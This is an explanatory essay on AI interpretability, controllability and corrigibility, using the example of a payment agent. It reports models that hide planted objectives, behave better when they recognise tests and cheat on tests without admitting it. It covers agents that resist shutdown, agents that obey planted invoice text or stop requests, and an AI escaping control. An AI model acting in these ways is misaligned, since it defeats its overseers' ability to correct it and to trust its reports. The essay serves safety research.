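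Work in 2026 has begun to separate these contributions. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that it does not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read replies. Some tools that performed well on their own did not help the agent, so a good score for an interpretability method does not guarantee a better investigation. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to expose than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Marks and colleagues' target model had learned partly from documents, so auditors may have less success with other models.

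Developers have also used these methods on models they were about to release. Anthropic read Claude Mythos Preview's activations for signs that the model suspected a test. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company also suppressed the internal representations that seemed to stand for "this is a test", and misbehaviour rose in some of the tests. This supports the claim that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test, which Anthropic could not have established by reading the model's output.

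### Why the model's own account is weak evidence

Asking the model why it did something would take much less work. But a model writes its explanation as it writes anything else, by picking likely fragments of text, and training rarely checks the explanation against what the model computed.

Anthropic used circuit tracing to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it had added 36 and 59. The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, while the other worked out that the last digit had to be 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and to do it in a different way that its training rewarded. There was no sign that it was trying to deceive.

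People also make mistakes when explaining their own choices. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have had an effect.

Models may have some real access to their internal states. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model while it was running, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials under the best settings. Guessing is unlikely to explain this, since the prompt contained no clue to the concept. But the model failed in the other 80 per cent or so, which makes its reports about its internal states unreliable.

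Some models also have a motive to leave things out, or have at least been trained to. The target model in the auditing game hid its objective because its developers had trained it to, and the models that cheated in AISI's cybersecurity tests often did not fully admit it. Reasoning text written before the act is somewhat better evidence, but it can also omit what influenced the decision. A model's account is best treated as a hypothesis to test. If the payment agent attributes its decision to the word "urgent", the firm can delete the word and run the invoice again.

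### One act and a disposition

If the firm does this and establishes that a hidden instruction caused the agent to pay invoice 814, it has explained only that payment. Before it lets the agent order stock, it needs to know how the agent tends to behave, and several tendencies could explain the same payment. The agent may obey any text that looks like a command, or only commands that appear to come from the manager, or it may have failed to check the register because of some other flaw that the instruction happened to expose.

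Hempel and Oppenheim also distinguished explaining a particular event from explaining a general law. They explained why an oar looks bent in water by the law of refraction and facts about that oar, and they explained the law itself by the more general wave theory of light. An attribution graph is the first kind of explanation, since it covers one prompt. Researchers can draw graphs for many prompts and look for recurring parts, but they have to show that the same mechanism is at work across them.

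Some studies have at least partly explained a disposition. In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI investigated emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on flawed code becomes hostile on unrelated subjects. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after such training and found several that had grown stronger. The most important was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. A single internal change therefore accounted for bad behaviour on many different questions, which no graph of a single answer could have shown. The feature also helped to distinguish misaligned models from normal ones. The study did not explain why flawed code strengthens the feature, and researchers looked for it only after the surprising behaviour had appeared.

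### What research can deliver now

Researchers can now give partial causal accounts of behaviours that they choose in advance, with tests to back them up. Nobody can give a complete account of a frontier model. The features found so far leave part of the computation unexplained, the graphs are readable for a minority of prompts, and each takes hours of expert work when a busy model answers millions of prompts a day. (Some writers argue that advanced AI must always be incomprehensible, which is a much stronger claim than that current methods fall short.)

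Researchers disagree about which methods deserve more effort. In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and gave autoencoders lower priority. That is a good reason to use probes to detect a known problem. It matters less when researchers are looking for a cause they haven't thought of, because an autoencoder, unlike a probe, may reveal a feature they didn't know to look for. The evidence for this advantage is still a modest number of successful cases.

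Developers can make a published explanation easier to check by stating which behaviour it covers, what the proposed cause is, how much the behaviour changed when researchers altered that cause, and what the explanation predicts for cases they had not yet examined. For example, a developer might explain unapproved payments by saying that the model treats text from suppliers as instructions. Others could test that explanation more easily if the developer also reported that suppressing the feature thought to be responsible cut unapproved payments on 500 test invoices from 25 to 3, and predicted a similar fall for e-mailed orders.

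If the firm rents the model and has no access to the activations, it cannot make such a claim itself, but it can still change the inputs. If a hidden order raises the breach rate to 1 in 20, 500 runs of the doctored invoice, with the bank connection simulated, should produce about 25 unapproved payments, and 500 runs with the order deleted will probably produce one or none. The manager could conclude from this difference that a clearer register won't help and that she should have suppliers' text filtered before the agent reads it, though she still wouldn't know how the model came to obey the supplier.

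## Controllability: being able to steer, correct or stop a system

Once the manager knows that suppliers' hidden orders cause the breaches, she still needs the power to do something about them. Filtering suppliers' text would help, but only if the firm can change what the agent reads, and a vendor that hosts the agent may not allow that. People who say that an AI system is "under control" can mean any of four powers:

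- *Steering* means getting a wanted output from the system, such as a polite reply to a supplier who is chasing a payment.
- *Restricting* means removing options, as the lock on the bank connection does.
- *Interrupting* means stopping the agent in the middle of its work.
- *Correcting* means changing the agent, through new instructions, further training or replacement, without resistance from the agent.

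The firm can have one of these powers without the others. If the agent writes exactly the letters the manager asks for but runs on a vendor's server that nobody at the firm can switch off, the firm can steer the agent but not interrupt it. The lock prevents unapproved payments but doesn't improve the agent's letters. Cutting the power halts every payment, good and bad, and the agent still has the same fault when someone turns it on again. The vendor may also retrain the agent easily every quarter, even though nobody can halt a bad payment on the day it is made.

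### Steering and the reachable set

Control engineers have asked since Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960 whether inputs can bring a system from one state to another. The outputs that some available input can produce from a given starting point form the *reachable set*. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied this idea to language models. For a starting text *x*₀ and prompts of at most *k* tokens, the set is

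*R*ₖ(*x*₀) = { *y* : some prompt of at most *k* tokens makes the model continue *x*₀ with *y* }.

"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" calls a model *k*-ε controllable on a collection of test cases if, in at least a share 1 − ε of them, some prompt of at most *k* tokens makes the model produce the wanted output.

Researchers took starting texts from Wikipedia and used a search program to look for prompts that would make three early open models, the largest with 40 billion parameters, produce a chosen next token. When the target was the token that came next in the Wikipedia text, a prompt of up to ten tokens could produce it at least 97 per cent of the time. When the target was one of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely, a prompt of up to ten tokens could produce it at least 85 per cent of the time. Some of the tokens the model rated least likely became its first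 choice after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

This is a lot of steering power, but the manager may not be able to use it. The experiments show that a suitable prompt exists, but it may be a string that no person would think of writing. They also concern single tokens, not whole letters or payments. A supplier who can get the agent to read text has some of the same power. An output that almost never occurs in ordinary use can still be in the reachable set, so its rarity doesn't ensure that someone can't produce it deliberately.

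*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and two universities, examines what people can get from a model by making ordinary requests. It treats a conversation as a control process, with an opening text as the starting point and the user's messages as inputs. A program scores each reply. The *controllable set* contains the scores that a user can reach from nearly every starting point.

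Nobody can try every message, so the method relies on samples. Suppose the scores fall into *N* ranges, and the researchers agree to ignore any range that comes up with a probability below *p*. The chance that *m* sampled conversations all miss a range of probability *p* is (1 − *p*)ᵐ. There are at most *N* such ranges, so the chance of missing any of them is at most *N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the researchers need

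*m* ≥ log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*),

and at least *N* samples in any case. With ten ranges and *p* and δ both at 5 per cent, 104 conversations are enough for one starting point.

A second formula gives the number of starting points:

*k* ≥ log(εδ′) / log(1 − α).

Here α is the share of starting points that may fail to reach a score, ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include, and δ′ is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. If α is 10 per cent and ε and δ′ are both 5 per cent, *k* is 57. But all 57 reachable sets have to be right at once, so each needs a stricter δ. Setting δ at 0.1 per cent raises *m* to 180, which brings the total to 10,260 conversations and gives an overall confidence of about 90 per cent. The calculation can be done without knowing what goes on inside the model.

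In the main test, the user asked for a story with a certain level of formality, from 0 to 1. After each attempt, the user told the model the story's score and whether it was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the three small models could cover the full range within five turns. After five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B couldn't. The models often overshot the target despite the feedback.

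Larger versions of Qwen could reach more of the range. They also came closer to the requested level, although most of that improvement was among the smallest versions and it levelled off at about 4 billion parameters. Without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter version missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for levels picked at random. Results also varied with the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing text of a requested length, while the best image model was typically off by about 3.5 objects when asked for between 0 and 20.

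Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and that developers should measure it for each use. This seems fair for small models, though leading systems are much larger and may do better. The guarantees also apply only to the kinds of prompt, starting point and score that the researchers chose. The method is better suited to checking that a system can produce a wanted output than to ruling out a rare bad one. To detect an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the firm would need about 3,700 sampled runs from a single starting point, and the results still wouldn't cover a supplier who writes a kind of invoice missing from the sample.

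### Taking options away

A restriction limits what the whole agent can do, whatever anyone writes in the prompt. With a payment lock in place, for example, the agent can no longer make an unapproved payment. The lock's rule is ordinary code written by people, so the firm can test it like other software, without understanding how the model works.

Restricting the agent this way has two drawbacks. Someone has to define each forbidden act in advance, in terms a program can check, and no one can define "payments the firm will regret" in such terms. Tight restrictions also block useful actions. An agent that may pay only suppliers on a fixed list can't pay an unlisted plumber in an emergency.

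### The off-switch game

The firm needs to be able to stop the agent in case it does something that nobody thought to forbid. A stop button is of little use if the agent can disable it and has a reason to. An agent built to settle as many invoices as possible has such a reason, even without anything like a fear of death, because it will settle fewer if someone turns it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with the example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

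*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give a machine a reason not to disable its off switch. In the game, the machine is trying to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a human who knows the act's true worth, she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The machine does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off, because she has information that it lacks.

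Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Blocking good acts then loses 6*e* on average, and allowing bad ones loses another 8*e*. Deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*, so it stops being the best choice once she errs more than about 43 per cent of the time. In these cases, the more confident the machine is, the lower the error rate at which it does better not to defer.

| What the machine believes | Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer | Best choice |
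|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 | Defer |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | 50% | −2 | 0 | −1 | Switch off |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% of −20 | 0% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | Defer |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% of −20 | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 | Act at once |
| Certain of +10 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | Act or defer |
| Certain of +10 | 1% | 10 | 0 | 9.9 | Act at once |

A machine that is certain of an act's value gains nothing by asking a human first, and even the smallest chance of human error gives it a reason to go ahead without asking. Sometimes people would want this. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. (Their model of human error is more realistic than the table's, with mistakes more common when less is at stake.) But the machine may be wrong. If the act is really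 worth −20, a machine that is certain it is worth +10 will treat the human's attempt to stop it as a mistake.

The result therefore depends on the machine starting with the right uncertainty about what people value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a reply to this line of work, shows that machines that learn human values can resist shutdown if designers make mistakes in their initial beliefs or in how they represent rewards. It concludes that the theorems do not replace a working shutdown button. The payment agent doesn't calculate payoffs like those in the table, so the game describes an incentive that designers might create, not how current models behave.

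### Corrigibility

Even in the ideal game, the incentive to defer shrinks as the machine becomes surer of what people want. Some researchers have therefore looked for agents that would accept correction even when they are confident that they are right. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system *corrigible* if it goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reason to resist. They made four demands of such a system, which for the payment agent would come to this:

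- It lets the firm change it or turn it off, or helps the firm do so.
- It does not deceive or manipulate the staff, for example by hiding breaches that would lead them to turn it off.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a stop button that has come loose from its wire.
- It keeps the firm's power to correct it intact as it changes or creates further agents.

A simple stop button covers only part of the first demand. The fourth is easy to overlook. If the payment agent starts a second agent to handle foreign invoices and then obeys an order to stop, the second agent may keep paying. The mathematical model of shutdown in *Human Control* (2023) allows for this by separating the agent's decision to obey from whether the system, including any agents it has created, has shut down.

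One early idea was to make the agent indifferent to the button. Suppose the agent expects a score of 100 if it keeps running and 0 if someone turns it off. It has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. A bonus of 110 for being off would give it a reason to get the button pressed, while a bonus of exactly 100 would give it no reason to do either. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, proposed a correction that would keep the two scores equal as circumstances changed. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken button, which the third demand requires. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the work in *New paper* (2014), which described the problem as wide open because no proposal had met all the demands.

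The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to the people with legitimate authority over it, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that some current models stopped work because of a stop request planted in a file they were reading. A supplier could plant such a request to make a submissive payment agent hold up a competitor's money.

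### Three theorems about shutdown

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) narrows the question to agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about when this combination fails. "Preference" here describes how an agent chooses and does not imply that it has feelings.

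The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, act to make a press less likely, or act to make one more likely. It applies if the agent meets six conditions:

- Its ranking of two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it prefers.
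- It doesn't mind if probability moves between outcomes it finds equally good.
- It doesn't care about interfering with the button as such, only about what follows.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press of the button if it prefers the outcome in which nobody presses it, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome in which someone does. The proof is mostly routine, because interfering makes the agent's preferred outcome more likely and has no other downside for the agent.

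This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The second theorem shows that such neutrality is hard to maintain if the agent can compare any two outcomes, a condition called *completeness*. Thornley imagines an agent that prefers to discover more facts. It may find from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run, which ends when someone presses the button, or a long run. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a long run to 3 in a short one. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run.

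Interference usually takes time and resources, but the third theorem gives reason to think that patient agents will sometimes interfere anyway. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose also that it sees no difference between shutting down at once and running for one more step without finding anything. It will then give up the 50 facts, and the resources it would have spent finding them, if doing so prevents a shutdown before the second step. More patient agents will give up more, but an agent with no patience is not much use for long tasks.

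Together, the theorems imply that people can be sure an agent will leave the button alone only if they are sure it breaks at least one of the conditions. Thornley examined the conditions and found none where breaking it was clearly both feasible in a useful agent and likely to keep that agent safe to shut down.

### Replies to the theorems

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street but drops it when he tells it to. A request can change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, much as in the off-switch game, and the agent may also care about people's wishes. An agent that cares about them would not be indifferent between obeying a request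 and defying it, so it would break the last of Thornley's six conditions.

Thornley considered training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but he worries that nobody could confirm that the training had worked. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that its trainers had thought of, or its dislike might be strong enough for the training tasks but too weak when it has much more to gain. Thorstad thinks this standard is too strict for shutdowns that would avert an existential catastrophe, because an agent may often disobey and still heed an emphatic warning that it is about to cause a disaster.

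Much of this disagreement is about how training carries over to new situations. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár analysed agents by assuming that all goals that fit the training equally well are equally likely to result from it. They found that in some unfamiliar situations, most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He seems right that the assumption is unrealistic for current models, which apply much of what they learn to new cases. But training can also carry over in ways nobody intended. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on flawed code made a model give hostile answers on unrelated subjects.

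Neither the theorems nor Thorstad's reply settles whether future agents will resist being stopped, and experiments haven't either. Biyani and colleagues found that each of seven current models failed to comply with a stop request in at least one scenario. But their tasks were mostly routine computer work, and Thorstad had already argued that earlier tests of this kind are weak evidence about catastrophes because nothing serious was at stake.

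### Designs that might accept correction

Thornley proposes breaking completeness by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would try to settle as many invoices as possible whether it ran for an hour or a day, but would have no preference between the two lengths. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested a version of this in simple grid worlds where agents collect coins and can press a button to lengthen the game. Their reward trained the agents to choose each length about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within it.

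Thorstad objects that this approach makes an agent less useful. Suppose the payment agent can settle 50 invoices in a normal session, or 500 if it extends the session. An ordinary agent will extend it and settle 500, while one that picks each length half the time will settle 275 on average. The second agent still gets the maximum usefulness score on Cullen's measure, which compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A firm could avoid some of the loss by setting the length of each session itself, but not in work where the agent has to judge how long to spend on a task.

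*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) claims to avoid such a trade-off for nearly any goal. The agent's target at each step is a forecast of the reward it would receive if it could block changes to its goal at no cost, so actually blocking a change should gain it nothing. The agent must also pursue this target one step at a time, without planning to raise later scores. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in grid worlds and in language models that were given the idea in their prompts. Neither test closely resembles retraining a capable agent that objects.

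Other designs also depend on strong assumptions. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that meets six requirements for corrigibility, provided that three formal conditions hold, the environment is favourable and its builders take certain physical precautions. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down. If it escaped control, it would turn itself off rather than harm people, which would also alert its developers to what it could do. Soares and colleagues had earlier pointed out that such an agent has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this is not so serious, but an agent that handles payments would have a reason to pay the wrong supplier if doing so could get it switched off.

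### People at the controls

All these designs assume that someone knows when to intervene. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what human control requires if it is to be more than a formality. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for the harm. The paper sets two necessary conditions:

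- *Tracking:* the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing:* it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every payment. If the firm doesn't want to pay for goods it hasn't received, an agent that withholds payment when a delivery doesn't arrive is tracking that reason, even if nobody is supervising it. The tracing condition fails if, after a bad payment, the vendor blames the firm's settings, the firm blames the model, and nobody understood the system well enough to answer for it. Putting a clerk's name on each approval doesn't solve this if she could not have known what she was approving. The conditions are also hard to turn into a test. The firm needs to understand the agent's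 dispositions to know that it will track a reason in new cases, and current methods can explain those dispositions only in part.

People have a poor record of overseeing algorithms. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee such algorithms. He found that the evidence did not support the policies' assumption that people can judge when an algorithm is wrong and override it appropriately. He also argued that these policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the human who checks it. Green wants agencies to show that their oversight works before they rely on it.

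Later experiments help show how large the problem is. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, even the least experienced group rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, that group rated only about 20 per cent correctly, and the most experienced group's score fell from 82 to about 46 per cent. In the same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found that a deliberately biased AI model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and that showing them explanations of its predictions did not significantly reduce the harm.

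These tests were staged, with many more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, and people do not always make things worse. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone. Oversight is therefore more promising where the overseer has an advantage, such as knowing whether the goods arrived.

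In the off-switch game, the machine has no reason to avoid a reviewer who approves everything. Deferring to her has the same value as acting at once (−2 in the first example), so asking her doesn't reduce the machine's payoff or protect anyone. The firm can check whether its own reviewers approve everything by adding invoices with known faults to the queue and counting how many they stop.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. A reviewer's failure to stop a payment is far less serious. If the payment agent ignores a stop order, the bank can still freeze the account and the vendor can turn off the server. Control is lost in the report's sense only if every such measure fails or requires extreme sacrifices.

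### Which powers research can deliver

People can restrict and interrupt a system in bounded settings, where they can list the harmful acts, enforce the limits outside the model, and tolerate the delay before a stop takes effect. The firm using the payment agent, for example, can do this without relying on the model to obey an order to stop. The firm can keep approvals in a register that the agent cannot change, set a daily limit at the bank, and hold the credentials the agent needs to pay. It can also practise a shutdown and measure how many payments leave between the order and the last transfer, including any by agents that the first one started.

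Developers can measure and improve steering for particular tasks. Methods like GenCtrl's would let a vendor state which outputs a customer can reliably get, from which kinds of starting point, and with what confidence.

Nobody has shown that AI systems can be made reliably correctable. Developers routinely retrain and replace models, but this is only limited evidence about systems that could interfere with correction. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. People can shut it down whatever its goal is, because it doesn't know that they can and couldn't prevent it. A more capable agent might know about shutdown and be able to prevent it. Some writers argue that nobody could contain systems far more capable than people. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) finds no demonstrated way to build constraints into such systems that they could not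 get round. It leaves open that such a system might accept correction for reasons of its own, but a developer could not rely on that without some way to check those reasons.

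## What engineering theory proves about the four properties

Nobody has a complete description of a large language model, so most of what people know about its four properties comes from experiments. Engineers often do have a complete description of simpler machines, such as a pump or a lift controller, and can use it to prove that a machine has one property and lacks another, sometimes in a few lines of algebra.

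### Two machines with two numbers

Kalman described a machine by its *state*, a list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes everything the machine will do. Take a machine whose state *x* has two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and which moves in steps:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *A* *x*(*t*) + *B* *u*(*t*), with the reading *y*(*t*) = *C* *x*(*t*).

Here *u* is the operator's input and *y* is the reading on the only dial she can see. The matrix *A* sets how the state changes by itself, *B* sets how the input affects it, and *C* sets what the dial shows.

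The machine is *controllable* if inputs can take it from any state to any other. It is *observable* if the operator can work out its state from the readings and her own inputs. With two numbers in the state, two steps are enough to test both. After two steps the inputs have contributed *AB* *u*(0) + *B* *u*(1), which can reach every target only if *B* and *AB* do not lie on the same line. Without any input, the first two readings are *Cx* and *CAx*, which give two equations for two unknowns. Each property therefore holds exactly when the corresponding two-by-two matrix has rank 2, or equivalently a nonzero determinant.

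Let *A* = diag(1, 2), so *x*₁ stays constant and *x*₂ doubles at each step. The two machines below differ only in where the input enters and what the dial shows.

| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | (1, 0)ᵀ: the input changes *x*₁ only | (1, 1)ᵀ: the input changes both numbers |
| *C* | (1, 1): the dial shows the sum | (1, 0): the dial shows *x*₁ only |
| Columns *B* and *AB* | (1, 0)ᵀ and (1, 0)ᵀ | (1, 1)ᵀ and (1, 2)ᵀ |
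| Determinant, rank | 0, rank 1: not controllable | 1, rank 2: controllable |
| Rows *C* and *CA* | (1, 1) and (1, 2) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) |
| Determinant, rank | 1, rank 2: observable | 0, rank 1: not observable |

Suppose the first machine starts at (3, 5) and the operator does nothing. The dial reads 8 and then 13. Only *x*₂ can have caused the rise, and it doubles at each step, so *x*₂ began at 5 and *x*₁ at 3. The operator now knows that *x*₂ will go on to 20, 40 and 80, but none of her inputs can affect it.

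The second machine gives her the control she lacked. Starting from (0, 0), an input of 2 followed by an input of 1 brings it to (3, 5). But she can't tell (3, 5) from (3, 6), because both always produce the same readings. Inputs of −17 and 14 would bring (3, 5) to (0, 0). If the machine was really at (3, 6), the same inputs leave *x*₂ at 4, and it starts doubling again while the dial stays at zero. Controllability in Kalman's sense guarantees only that suitable inputs exist. The same limit applies to the reachable sets of language models.

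Transposing *A* and swapping the roles of *B* and *C* turns the test for control into the test for observation, and the first machine into the second. Engineers call this relationship *duality*. A method for solving one problem can therefore usually be adapted to the other, but a machine can still pass one test and fail the other, as both of these do.

Observability also requires information about the whole state, which is more than a monitor usually needs. The dial on the second machine, for example, is enough to check that *x*₁ never exceeds 10.

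### Rules that a finite record can settle

Software engineers more often want to check a rule about events, such as payments, than to recover a list of numbers. In *runtime verification*, a monitor reads a program's events as they happen and checks them against a rule. This is difficult because the monitor's record of events is always finite, while the rule may apply to a program that never stops.

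Call a finite history *bad* if every possible continuation breaks the rule, and *good* if every possible continuation keeps it. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, uses the standard definition, by which a rule is monitorable if

for every finite history *u* there is a finite continuation *v* such that *uv* is good or bad.

The rule "the agent never pays an unapproved invoice" is monitorable because, however long the record, a single unapproved payment would prove a violation. No record can prove that the agent will always comply, since it might still break the rule tomorrow, so the monitor of an agent that never breaks it reports "undecided" forever.

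"The agent answers requests infinitely often" does not qualify. A year of silence could be followed by an answer every day, and a thousand quick answers could be followed by endless silence, so no finite history is good or bad. Bauer's own example, that every request will eventually be answered, fails for the same reason. The usual fix is to add a deadline. If the firm requires an answer to each request within 24 hours, a history becomes bad at the first missed deadline.

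Under this definition, a verdict must always remain possible, but it may never come. Lecture notes by Bollig (2026), *Runtime Verification*, include a rule of the form "*p* happens at some time, or *r* holds at all times". For the firm, this might be "the agent files a closing report at some time, or the account is never overdrawn". Once the account has been overdrawn, the agent could still satisfy the rule by filing the report, so a verdict remains possible and the rule is monitorable. If the agent never files one, it has broken the rule, but the monitor can never detect the violation.

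*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) reports that monitorability has no generally accepted definition, and that a rule can be monitorable under one definition but not another. It orders the definitions by how much the monitor has to guarantee. Under the weakest definition, the monitor only has to avoid wrong verdicts, so every rule is monitorable, because the monitor can avoid them by giving no verdict at all. Under the strongest, it has to recognise every breach and every case in which the program keeps the rule.

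If a program may stop at any moment, almost no rules reach the top of the scale. Before its first invoice, the agent has kept the rule against unapproved payments. Because it could stop there, the monitor has to report that it kept the rule. Monitors in this theory can't withdraw a verdict, so the report would become false if the agent later made an unapproved payment. The only exceptions are rules that every run keeps or every run breaks. A vendor who calls a rule "monitorable" should therefore say whether the monitor will catch every breach or only some.

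### A fault that shows only afterwards

Bauer's definition also assumes that the monitor sees every event. Often it sees only some of them, like the bank that sees payments but not approvals. Engineers study such cases as *partially observed discrete-event systems*, which move between a finite number of states as events occur, some of them hidden from the monitor.

Suppose one of the hidden events is a fault. The machine is *diagnosable* if an observer can always be certain of the fault within a finite number of steps after it occurs. It is *predictable*, or *prognosable*, if the observer can always be certain that the fault is coming before it occurs. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) describes predictability as having no missed faults and no false alarms.

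A machine with four states can have the first property without the second:

```
start --a--> fork --hidden fault--> faulty --b--> faulty --b--> ...
             fork --c-------------> sound  --c--> sound  --c--> ...
```

After the signal *a*, the machine either suffers the hidden fault and emits *b* forever, or stays fault-free and emits *c* forever. The first *b* proves that the fault has happened, so the machine is diagnosable. To predict the fault, an alarm would have to come before it, either at the start or just after *a*. The machine could still stay fault-free at both points, so any such alarm might be false, and the machine is therefore not predictable. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhao, Yin and Li, 2022) includes a six-state example with the same pattern.

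Small changes to the machine can remove diagnosability too. If the faulty branch also emitted *c* for ever, the fault would leave no trace. Bollig gives a subtler case. A faulty machine behaves normally at first, and an observer can always detect the fault eventually, but no fixed number of steps is guaranteed to be enough. The usual definition of diagnosability requires a limit on this delay, and a firm that wants to recall a payment needs one too.

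If an observer can always detect a fault within a limit of *D* steps, she can also always certify, after *D* steps without a detection, that no fault had occurred up to *D* steps ago. Bollig proves that these two abilities are equivalent for a single observer. They are not equivalent when several observers each see part of the events and can't combine what they know, such as a bank and an auditor who never talk.

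### Why prediction brings detection with it

In these machines, every predictable fault is also diagnosable, under the standard assumptions that the machine never halts and never runs for ever without a visible event. *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems* (Hu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to Genc and Lafortune.

Suppose an alarm has sounded and the fault is certain to occur within *n* steps. The observer can then establish that it has occurred by waiting. Visible events keep coming, and only a limited number of hidden ones can occur between them, so after enough visible events she knows that at least *n* steps have passed. The fault must have happened by then, even if nothing she has seen since the alarm looks unusual. Without the assumptions, the machine might stop or produce only hidden events just after the alarm, and she would not know whether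 the fault had occurred.

The same result follows from the way Zhao and colleagues write the two properties, as conditions on pairs of runs:

- *Predictable:* if two runs look the same until a fault occurs in the first, then a fault occurs at some time in the second.
- *Diagnosable:* if two runs look the same for ever and a fault occurs in the first, then a fault occurs at some time in the second.

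If two runs look the same forever, they also look the same until the fault. The first condition therefore rules out every pair that the second rules out, so a machine that meets the first also meets the second.

This doesn't apply to forecasts of rates. The finance manager who expects two unapproved payments in March may be right without finding out which two. Predictability here means warning of each fault in each run with certainty, far more than any current forecast of an AI agent provides.

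Engineers can check diagnosability mechanically by building what Yin calls a *twin plant*, two copies of the machine that run side by side and can take any paths whose visible events match. If the pair can loop forever with one copy faulty and the other sound, an observer might never learn which one she was watching, so the machine is not diagnosable. A machine with 1,000 states has at most a million pairs of states to search.

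### Supervisors that disable events

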